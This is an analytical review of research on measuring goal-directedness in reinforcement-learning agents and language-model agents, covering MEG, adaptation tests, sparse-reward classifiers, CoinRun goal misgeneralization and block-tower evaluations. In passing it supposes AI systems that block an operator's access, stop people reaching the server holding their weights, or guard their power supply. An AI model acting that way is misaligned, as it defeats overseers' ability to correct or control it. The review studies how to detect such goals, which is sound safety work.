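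In the third counterexample, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the third property applies here, because one could say that the mouse's choices lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. The score is zero even so, because every policy has the same expected utility and the most random policy is again to move at random. Two doors into the same room would give the same result. If we made the mouse's route part of the target, the score could be positive, but it would then measure whether the mouse wants to go left, not whether it wants to reach the black hole.

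So none of the three shows that MEG is too permissive, as long as the options are real. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves describe this group of problems as technical and easy to address.

### A second mouse

The fourth counterexample has two mice in the grid. They decide where to move at the same time, and each smells the cheese and observes the other's decision. Each decision is then a cause of the other, which makes a loop in the diagram, and MEG's causal models can't contain loops.

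As described, the situation is hardly possible, because a mouse can't respond to a choice the other hasn't made yet. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) represents games with several agents by diagrams with no loops among the moves. It allows loops only among the rules by which the agents choose, since the best way for one mouse to play may depend on how the other plays.

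Rajcic and Søgaard answer that working out what behaviour two such players would settle into becomes exponentially harder as the number of decisions grows. That is true, but we don't have to work it out to score a given mouse, because we can treat the second mouse, with its current behaviour, as part of the first one's surroundings.

However, the score depends on what the first mouse would have gained by acting differently, and that may depend on whether the second mouse would have changed its behaviour in response. Hurrying wins the cheese if the second mouse stays slow, but might gain nothing if the second mouse would start to hurry too. The formula gives an answer on either assumption, but somebody has to choose one. The same problem would come up with any AI system that deals with people or other AI systems.

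### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is harder to answer. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only secure it for later, and whether it would follow the protein if somebody separated it from the rest of the cheese. In general, how do we distinguish a system that aims at one state from a system that aims at the same state plus one more condition?

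MEG can sometimes distinguish them. Suppose four boxes contain cheddar, brie, gouda and a pebble, and a mouse picks one of the three cheeses at random. The hypothesis that it wants cheese gives each cheese a probability of ⅓, compared with ¼ by chance, so the score is log(4/3), or 0.29. A more detailed hypothesis about which cheese it prefers doesn't raise the score. A second mouse always takes the cheddar. It also scores 0.29 for wanting cheese in general, but log 4, or 1.39, for wanting cheddar. So the first mouse seems to want any cheese, while the second seems to want cheddar.

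If cheddar were the only cheese on offer, the two hypotheses would get the same score. We can separate them only in a situation where they predict different actions, as in the plankton experiment, and experimenters will vary only the conditions they think of. The objection still holds in the sense that no finite set of trials settles every question about the mouse's goal, and we may not be able to tell from the score which questions we left out.

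MEG is also biased towards more detailed targets. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions affect a distant target only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer target. A mouse that moves twice and may end up at the cheese must therefore score at least as high for its final position as for reaching the cheese. They consider this useful because a system that aims at something next week will also show signs of aiming at something tomorrow, so researchers needn't look arbitrarily far ahead. But it also means the highest score doesn't identify the final goal. A system that blocks an operator's access to finish a task might score at least as high for blocking the access as for finishing the task.

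### Difficulties that the paper raises itself

The worst possible policy scores as high as the best. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69, the same as one that always runs to it. This follows from the first property, because multiplying the utility function by −1 turns one mouse's goal into the other's without changing the score. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time is very unlikely to be doing so by accident. They also suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which measures performance against a system's capability, likewise gives worse-than-random behaviour a negative score.

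The choice of variables matters more. If the target is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is Shah's trick in another form. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say that scoring a language model for the text it produces would tell us little. They avoid the trick by leaving the actions out of the target.

The twitching robot whose ten moves take it two places to the right shows how much the score depends on the choice of target. If the target is its moves, it scores 10 × log 3, or about 11. If the target is only its final position, the best hypothesis is that it wants to be two places to the right. Of the 59,049 possible lists of ten moves, 6,765 end there, so the score is log(59,049 / 6,765), or about 2.2. If the target is the weather, the score is zero. Leaving out the right variable can be as misleading as including the wrong one, because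 a system that pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a low score.

Two nearly identical policies can also get very different MEG scores. Suppose two mice each choose between two doors and then meet 100 junctions, each with cheese on one side. Both mice would always go to the cheese behind the left door and move at random behind the right door, and they differ only in which door they take. The mouse that takes the left door scores about 69, and the one that takes the right door scores 0. This happens because MEG averages over the situations a system actually gets into and ignores what it would have done elsewhere, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about AI risk.

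### Asking whether the system would adapt

Kenton and colleagues had defined an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. They contrast a firm, which would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

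MEG can wrongly rate the rock as highly goal-directed. If we treat its size as a decision among 100 possible sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score of log 100, or about 4.6.

Their own example is a mouse on ice. It stands in the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. It moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens if we change the ice, the cheese or both.

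| Moves as intended | Cheese on the right | Gets cheese by trying to go right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

In the third row the ice is so slippery that trying to go left is the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that learns this and switches to trying left is choosing its moves for their effects. A mouse with a habit of going right does equally well in the first row, but it keeps trying to go right in the third.

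The test can also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. Suppose we change the setup so that the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

This suggests a way to improve MEG, and MacDermott and colleagues mention applying their measure to altered environments as future work. The result depends, though, on whether we score the environments separately or together. In the first two rows, the adaptable mouse goes right and then left, and the habitual mouse goes right both times. If we score each row separately, both mice get 0.69 in both rows, because the habitual mouse makes the worst possible choice in the second row, and MEG scores the worst choice as high as the best. If we instead require one value of β to cover both rows, the adaptable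 mouse still averages 0.69 a move, but the habitual mouse drops to zero, because any β that predicts its move well in one row predicts it equally badly in the other.

### What the adaptation test costs

A thermostat fails the test because connecting it to a cooler doesn't change its rule. Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. They make a similar argument about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is fixed and generally doesn't adapt, so only the training process counts as an agent.

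They consider this an insight, since simple agents, such as the endgame tablebase, often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But the result is awkward for someone who wants to know about a system already in use. If training has produced a fixed policy that guards its power supply in every situation it is likely to meet, it doesn't help much to learn that the agent was the training process. Some fixed policies might pass the test by themselves, for instance if a system reads a notice that two controls have been swapped and uses them accordingly. In the discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors said he wanted to develop an idea of "proper agents", which adapt without anybody remaking them.

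The system must also know about the intervention for the test to work. A mouse that hasn't noticed the new ice will behave as before, whatever it wants. An experimenter can simply tell a person about a change, but a mouse may need many trials to learn of it. If the mouse doesn't adapt, the experimenter has to decide whether it doesn't care or hasn't yet learned of the change.

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but the proof relies on two strong assumptions. It assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, and that the experimenter can set up any fixed relation between a variable and its causes. Few real systems meet the first assumption. For example, the beginner who always loses at chess doesn't respond optimally. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still detect decisions, but it may also report some that aren't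 there. It also doesn't measure degrees of goal-directedness, so it can't show that one mouse is more goal-directed than another.

Perhaps the deepest problem is that the procedure requires us to sort variables into ordinary ones, such as where the cheese is today, and mechanisms, such as the rule that determines where cheese tends to be. MacDermott and colleagues object that the same situation can be written either way, and that the procedure finds an agent in one version and not in the other. A reader of the LessWrong summary similarly asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. The author replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, and that repeated trials give a natural way to sort the variables, since ordinary variables can change from one trial to the next and mechanisms stay fixed over many trials.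 This works well for a mouse in a laboratory but less well for people, who can change how they make decisions after a single event, as another reader, Roman Leventov, pointed out.

The same author said that the experiment is valuable mainly because somebody could run it in principle, which makes claims about agents clearer. That seems a fair description of what the paper achieved. MEG is easier to apply, but it also needs more than a record of behaviour. Researchers have to be able to run other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may become impractical in large environments.

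### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score like MEG only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and several descriptions of the same system's goals may predict equally well in different contexts. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that, because we can explain nearly any system's behaviour by some goal, we need a further standard to decide whether the system has a goal in a meaningful sense, and that the choice of standard is arbitrary.

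The definitions' defenders concede much of this. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables one chooses. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, their procedure finds that the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the model leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal, and if it leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision.

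But a result that depends on a choice can still be objective once someone has made the choice. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are matters of fact. Likewise, anyone who measures the 80 per cent mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese in the grid described above will get 0.19. Dennett gave Nozick much the same answer.

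The comparison with speed is limited because a simple rule converts speed relative to the train into speed relative to the ground, but no general rule converts a goal-directedness score for one set of variables into a score for another. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right about one common way of talking. The question "How goal-directed is this system?" has no single answer until someone specifies the goal, the situations, and the alternatives used for comparison.

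They compare the mouse to a language model that tries to stop people from gaining administrator access to the server that holds its weights. Here the choice of target needn't be arbitrary, because someone worried about losing control of the model has an obvious reason to choose access to the server. A lower score for a different target would not address that worry. Measures like MEG are less useful for finding out whether a system has any dangerous goal at all, because then nobody knows which variables to include.

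Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would settle the matter, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights didn't contain the goals. The layers of a purely linear network multiply together into a single rule that gives the network's decision boundary, so if the two tasks need different boundaries, the weights contain the answer and the classifiers failed to extract it. Goals are also harder to detect in raw weights than in activations, which Xu and Rivera used in the work Rajcic and Søgaard were criticising.

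Rajcic and Søgaard recommend instead that researchers use simulations to look for features such as persistence. This is sensible advice, especially given how much MEG misses when a system never gets into the relevant situation, but somebody still has to build the simulation and decide what the system would have to persist in for it to count. Rajcic and Søgaard also say the existing measures aren't fundamentally misguided. They mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions fit. The assumptions fit fairly well in a grid with one mouse and one piece of cheese.

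## Game-playing agents trained on known rewards

MEG can only score a system for a goal that someone proposes, and people have intuitions about very few possible systems. Researchers can get around both limits by making their own examples. They train many systems on chosen rewards, label each by its training, and look for whatever separates the groups. This works only if we can infer a system's goal from its training, and a 2021 experiment with a simple video game showed that we may not be able to.

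### Counting the rewards a policy is best for

A reward function gives a number to each state of an environment, or to each move. Shah's trick works because every policy is best for some reward function. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a project that Richard Ngo mentored, ask how large a share of reward functions a policy is best for. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One is to pick from all policies with equal probability. The other is to pick a random reward function and take a policy that is best for it, or nearly best. A policy's goal-directedness is

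G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, A and B, and at each step can stay or switch. It has four possible policies, each with probability ¼ if we pick a policy directly. Suppose we instead assign each room a random reward, which the robot receives for every step it spends there. The best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay, so "settle in A" and "settle in B" each have probability ½ and score 2. Always staying and always switching score 0, because neither is best unless the two rewards are exactly equal.

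Nobody has to propose a goal in advance to use this definition, but the score doesn't reveal what the goal is either.

Xu and Rivera also propose a stricter version, which compares sparse rewards with dense ones. A sparse reward function gives reward in only a few states. This makes it short to write down, so sparsity serves the same purpose as simplicity in Kosoy's measure. An optimal policy for a sparse reward function often has to take many unrewarded steps before it reaches a reward, which requires some foresight.

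There are too many reward functions to calculate G directly, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a random reward, then G = p/(1 − p). For "settle in A", p should be ⅔, which again gives G = 2.

### Ten states and a taxi

The simplest test used decision problems with ten states and four actions, where each action led to a fixed next state and staying put was always possible. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 of them, worked out the best policy for half, gave the other half random policies, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed put, followed by how many states could be reached from those it visited. Random policies stayed put more often. Policies made for a reward kept more states within reach, as earlier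 mathematical work on power-seeking had predicted. A small neural network did no better than a weighted sum of such features.

The classifiers failed at the stricter comparison between sparse and dense rewards, even though the problems were small enough to solve exactly and the labels were certain. When actions had random rather than fixed effects, the best policies for different rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so classifiers had little pattern to detect.

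Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a practice game with 500 states in which a driver picks up and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies on random rewards in every state and 50 on rewards in about five states (1 per cent). This time the classifiers could tell the sparse-reward policies from the dense-reward ones. To check what the classifiers had learned, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops. This should have made the policy look less goal-directed, but the classifiers' rating hardly changed.

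The classifiers were probably responding to how often a policy stayed in the same state. Staying put is a good sign of sparse rewards when only five states give any reward, because the best plan is to reach one of them and collect its reward repeatedly. But a taxi driver can deliver a passenger only once, so policies trained on the game's own fairly sparse reward looked as if they had been trained on a dense one. Xu and Rivera call these results inconclusive and accept that the failed check counts against their classifiers.

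### Sparse training in a language model

For language models, Xu and Rivera used an analogous setup, fine-tuning copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on maths word problems. Some copies learned from their errors on every word-piece, and others from only one or ten word-pieces chosen at random. Xu and Rivera then trained a probe, a small model that extracts information from a network's internal activations, to tell the copies apart, and tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. Accuracy was above 70 per cent for the densely trained models. The probe also ranked the models correctly by sparsity, with one-piece training the sparsest and ten-piece training in between.

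This probably has little to do with goals. Removing most of the rewards from a decision problem changes which policy is best. But the expected error on a randomly chosen word-piece equals the average error over all of them. If training picks a new word-piece each time, it pushes the model towards the same predictions as dense training, only with a noisier signal. The probe may have detected that noise, which would produce the same ordering. The sparse version also doesn't require foresight, because the model gets no credit for an early word-piece that helps with a later one.

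Xu and Rivera also tried the probe on a model trained by direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers and gives one signal per text. The probe classed the model as sparsely trained with about 66 per cent accuracy. They call this result tentative, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe would class any unfamiliar model as sparsely trained.

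They hope that better versions of the classifiers will eventually become part of the safety tests that developers run on new models, but say this would take substantial further research. They also speculate that ordinary pre-training, which corrects a model on every word-piece, could produce systems that are very capable and understand instructions without being goal-directed. Developers could then add goals with a reward that wouldn't have to spell out human preferences in full. That would be valuable, but it assumes that this kind of training doesn't produce goals, and the classifiers were meant to help test that assumption.

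### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program keeps generating new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising them. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

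Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2 per cent of levels were much more likely to go for it.

An agent trained only on the usual levels and an agent that had seen a few misplaced coins could do equally well on an ordinary level, even though the first is running to the right and the second is after the coin. So neither the training reward nor good behaviour in training is enough to identify an agent's goal. A definition that equates the goal with the training reward gives the wrong answer about the first agent. A definition based on success also fails, because that agent still runs competently after it stops earning reward.

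Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Their formal definition builds on Orseau, McGill and Legg's comparison of agents and devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, the agent family still explains its behaviour better than the device family does.

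The test used a grid world where the possible goals were the accessible squares. A path to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, where lower is better. This favours the agent by about eight million to one. A path that got stuck when the starting point moved scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, and the probability that it came from an agent was only 0.07.

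They never applied the formula to the CoinRun agent, because the calculation becomes impractical in large environments and it is hard to assign prior probabilities to the possible goals. The claim that the agent's goal was to move right therefore rests on judgement. One could object that "move right, and jump when something is in the way" is a habit rather than a goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going, so it doesn't seem to have been heading for any particular place. A fixed policy like this one also probably wouldn't count as an agent on Kenton and colleagues' test. But the jumping and dodging do help the agent move right, even in levels it has never seen, and its path can mostly be predicted from that goal.

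The permeable wall also raises a problem for internal definitions. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps correct the actor. Someone looking for a represented goal would naturally look in the critic. Its estimate was highest when the agent stood next to the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Yet the actor moved the agent through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. Inferring the goal from the critic would have led to a wrong prediction, so a definition that requires an inner representation must also require that the representation guides behaviour.

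Capability failures and goal failures aren't perfectly separable either. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about agents that set their own targets, some of which they can't reach. Teaching such an agent to better judge which targets it can reach reduces both kinds of failure, because the agent becomes less likely to favour a bad target. Some mistaken goals may therefore result from poor judgement about what is possible.

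### What later experiments added

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough to make the agent follow the coin anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) retrained the standard agent on 100,000 levels and got the same failure. It also reports an agent that learned to go for the coin after practising on levels with moved coins, without any reward information from those levels. So the same rewards can lead to different goals, depending on the training method and on what else the agent sees.

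Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few levels that separate two goals may not be enough to teach the right one. Suppose a mouse can earn at most 1 point per maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible result can therefore produce a mouse that seeks either the cheese or the corner. In two of their three games, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1 per cent was enough.

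Their remedy is a second program that chooses the training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is somewhere else, so the program gives it those levels more often. The strongest version remained robust even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it needed to be given the best achievable reward for each level. When the program had to estimate that reward from experience, the method sometimes did worse than ordinary training.

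Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict agents' goals from their training. They trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and in some cases then a second object. They then made each agent choose between pairs drawn from 24 objects, which form 276 possible pairs. For 108 of these agents, they fitted a score to each object, so that the difference between two scores set the odds of choosing one object over the other. A difference of 1 means choosing the higher-scoring object about 73 per cent of the time. In 89.73 per cent of pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, although nothing in the training required consistent choices.

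The agents' consistent ranking shows that what they learned extends in an orderly way to objects they had never seen. It doesn't show that they plan, because a reflex that steers towards the reddest thing in view would also produce a consistent ranking. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. A simple model of the whole training history predicted the agents' preferences better than one that used only the last stage, though ignoring the order of the stages made little difference. This gives some support to Ngo's hope of predicting a system's behaviour from its training, provided that the prediction takes into account more than the latest reward.

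### Whether the labels are circular

Labelling systems by their training seems circular. If we call sparsely trained policies more goal-directed and then build a classifier that recognises sparse training, we have only learned how to recognise sparse training. Xu and Rivera raise a version of this worry. They want to test whether a certain kind of training makes a policy goal-directed, so they shouldn't build that assumption into their classifiers.

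However, it is normal to start with provisional labels, as the history of scurvy shows. The procedure becomes circular only if researchers let nothing count against the labels. Xu and Rivera looked for evidence against the labels by scrambling the Taxi policies, and they found some. They also suggested that the account of coherence behind that check might be wrong. They may be right, but a researcher who always blames the check will never revise the definition.

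CoinRun gives a more definite reason to revise the labels. Its agent is rewarded only once, for reaching the coin, so Xu and Rivera's scheme would label it as sparsely trained. But the agent learned to move right, and it makes progress toward that goal at almost every step. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be common, because a goal with more frequent feedback is easier to learn. In the ten-state problems, the label described the policy itself, because Xu and Rivera had computed the best policy for each reward. In Taxi and the language models, the label describes only the training, and the policy may have learned something else.

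The label "sparse" may also be too crude. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines sparsity by the proportion of moves that earn a reward, and argues that this proportion is an unreliable guide to how hard a task is. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares three tasks with equally rare rewards and finds that the same bonus for exploring affects them quite differently. If sparsity is supposed to indicate foresight, labels based on how far ahead the best policy has to look would indicate it better.

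A better set of labels could come from what agents do after training. Researchers could train CoinRun agents with different proportions of misplaced coins, move the coin, and sort the agents into those that follow it and those that run to the right. Agents trained on a handful of levels could supply a third group, since they tend to memorise sequences of moves and fail when anything changes. Researchers could then test whether a classifier can identify an agent's group from its activations in ordinary levels, where the first two groups behave alike. The labels would still depend on the assumption that adapting to a moved coin is a sign of having a goal, but other tests could challenge it. All of these agents can be built, and the work would take little computing, since Xu and Rivera's Taxi experiments took about three hours on a laptop.

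### Whether the boundary carries over

A classifier learns whatever features separate its training examples, and those features may mean little in other settings. Staying put counted against a policy in the ten-state problems, where the comparison was with random policies, but in its favour in Taxi, where the comparison was with densely rewarded policies. Staying put doesn't by itself show whether a system is goal-directed, since a good goalkeeper and a broken robot both stay near one spot most of the time.

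Similar experiments can give different results about which features matter. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young's agents also learned from images of mazes, with the same training algorithm, but relied more on shape than on colour. Their predictions from agents with one stage of training also held for agents with two, but all their agents shared one network design and one kind of maze.

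Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that without exact criteria for having a goal, we can't properly evaluate how robust such a probe is. They add that a goal may not be fully encoded inside the system. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. The agent in the maze shows why this matters, because nothing in its training had separated "yellow" from "line" before the gem appeared. Errors can still be found without exact criteria, as when the scrambled Taxi policies exposed a fault in the classifiers.

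Nobody appears to have published a replication of Xu and Rivera's classifiers. Their language-model tests changed the dataset and the training method but always used the same type of model, so a probe that passed them might still fail on another type. It might also fail on the same model when that model has to act over many steps instead of predicting the next token in someone else's solution.

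## Language-model agents in block and grid tasks

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act repeatedly. The model reads a description of its situation, writes an action, reads the result, and chooses again. Researchers can test how well such agents pursue a goal by giving them very simple tasks. Two experiments, one with building blocks and one with small mazes, exposed different faults in definitions of goal-directedness based on how well a system performs. Both experiments are easy to build, and their code is public.

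### When failure means inability

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, and it picks the wrong pair. It may have put too little effort into measuring the blocks, or it may have done its best and still measured them badly. A definition based on performance can't distinguish these cases. MEG also has trouble telling them apart, because a system that tries hard but does badly gets a low score.

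In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula compares the model with what it could have done, instead of with perfection:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀])

R is the total reward on the task, π is the model's actual policy, and π₀ is a policy that acts at random. The maximum is over all policies π′ that have the same relevant capabilities as the model. A model scores 1 if it does as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 if it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means that the estimate of its capabilities was too low.

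The hard part is working out how well the model could have done. To estimate this, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks, tested the model on each one separately, and combined the results in a simulation.

For the two-block tower, the only subtask is estimating the height of one block. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the typical error. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took readings of 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm and submitted the average, 9.26 cm, which was 0.20 cm below the true height of 9.46 cm.

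The simulation then goes through these steps:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at the tower.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made in the subtask.
3. Pick the two blocks that now appear tallest.
4. Record the true height of the tower they make.

The average over 10,000 repetitions is the expected performance of a model that measures every block as carefully as it did in the subtask.

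Here is a small example with invented numbers. The blocks are 10, 8 and 7 cm tall, so the possible towers are 18, 17 and 15 cm, and a random choice averages 16.67 cm. In the subtask, the model's estimates were 0.6 cm too low, exactly right and 0.6 cm too high equally often. With errors of that size, the 10 cm block always looks tallest. The 7 cm block looks taller than the 8 cm one only if its own estimate is too high and the other is too low (7.6 against 7.4), which happens one time in nine. A model that used this ability in full would therefore build the 18 cm tower eight times in nine and the 17 cm tower otherwise, an average of 17.89 cm. If its actual towers average 17.4 cm, its score is

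(17.4 − 16.67) / (17.89 − 16.67) = 0.6

A second model might measure so badly that its towers could average at most 17.1 cm. If they do average 17.1 cm, the model scores 1, even though its towers are lower than the first model's.

### What the models did with the blocks

The experiment had four main tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
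| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, and build the towers move by move | The same, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

Five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, so the task is not hard. To make building harder, the software replaced one action in five with a random one and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one update in five.

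Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but excluded them because these models often made up the environment's responses.

Most models fell short of their capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results don't settle whether those two fell short. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Three of its readings were 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, which are too close to show reliably which block is tallest when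 errors are about a centimetre. The towers it built weren't the best possible.

Taking fewer readings isn't always a sign of low effort, though. In another run, the same model measured each of four blocks once, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest and built the tallest possible tower. Precise measurements of the short blocks would have been wasted. The formula handles this correctly because it depends on the finished tower, not the number of readings.

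More capable models did not always score higher on goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built requested arrangements almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they did no better than other models when they had to both plan and build, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the combined task but still scored very high, because they made similar mistakes when they only had to build.

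The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also mostly matched the results of a persistence test in which a 15-block tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. These results somewhat support treating goal-directedness as a property of a model and not just of one task, although every task used the same kind of blocks.

Prompts made some difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, mostly when there were five blocks. Encouragement doesn't teach a model to measure, so if it helps, the model must have had some ability that it wasn't using. But even with encouragement, the model stayed well below the level that the simulation predicted, which is surprising for one of the two most goal-directed models.

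### What the score assumes

The method works only if models put more effort into subtasks than into the whole task. A model that always takes a single reading makes poor estimates in the subtask, so the simulation predicts poor towers. The model then builds towers as poor as predicted and scores 1. The formula can detect a change in effort between the subtask and the whole task, but not low effort on both.

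Models might also do worse on the larger task because they handle long texts badly. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long as in the larger task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so length isn't the full explanation. Not knowing how to combine the steps could also lower the score. The models nearly always had the right idea, but in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

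A low score can also reflect a different goal. Developers train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model may stop measuring early for that reason. A model that scores 0.6 for building towers could still be strongly pursuing brevity. The measure can show whether a model puts less than full effort into an assigned task, but not whether it is pursuing another goal, and the argument about risk is mostly about goals that nobody put in the prompt.

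Rajcic and Søgaard suggest in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that adjusting for capability could handle their stone and black hole examples. It does so in an odd way, by leaving the score undefined when nothing the system can do would beat chance, since the numerator and denominator are then both zero. That seems better than the zero that MEG gives the mouse in a grid without cheese. But the score is unreliable when a system can do only slightly better than chance. If the best expected tower is 0.1 cm taller than the random average, an error of 0.1 cm in the average height of the model's towers changes its score by 1.

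### Acting on a mistaken map

A walker trying to get home with an out-of-date map may turn into a blocked street. The turn makes sense given what she believes about the streets, so it shouldn't count against her goal-directedness, even if she reads maps perfectly well. But Kosoy's measure showed the danger of crediting a system with convenient beliefs, so we need evidence of the beliefs that doesn't come from the behaviour they are meant to explain.

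Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for this evidence inside GPT-OSS-20B. Their agent had to reach a goal square by the shortest route. It saw the whole grid as text and moved up, down, left or right, one square at a time. It ran ten times on each of 300 grids, which measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes.

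The agent made an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It made no wrong moves in open grids, but a third of its moves in the most maze-like ones were wrong.

Arghal and colleagues then reflected and rotated the grids, swapped the start with the goal, and exchanged rows with columns. These changes keep a grid equally difficult but would disrupt an agent that relied on a habit such as always heading right, like the agent in CoinRun. They found no statistically significant change in the agent's performance.

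This is weaker evidence than it seems if the original goals were placed at random. A robot that can only go right would do better on the reflected grid if the goal had been on its left and worse if the goal had been on its right, so its average would barely change. The statistical test looks for a shift in one direction across all the pairs of grids, so it would probably miss this robot. A better test would check whether results on a grid and its reflection differ by more than results from two batches of runs on the same grid. The agent's high accuracy is better evidence against such a habit, because a robot that only went right could not make 97 per cent of its moves correctly.

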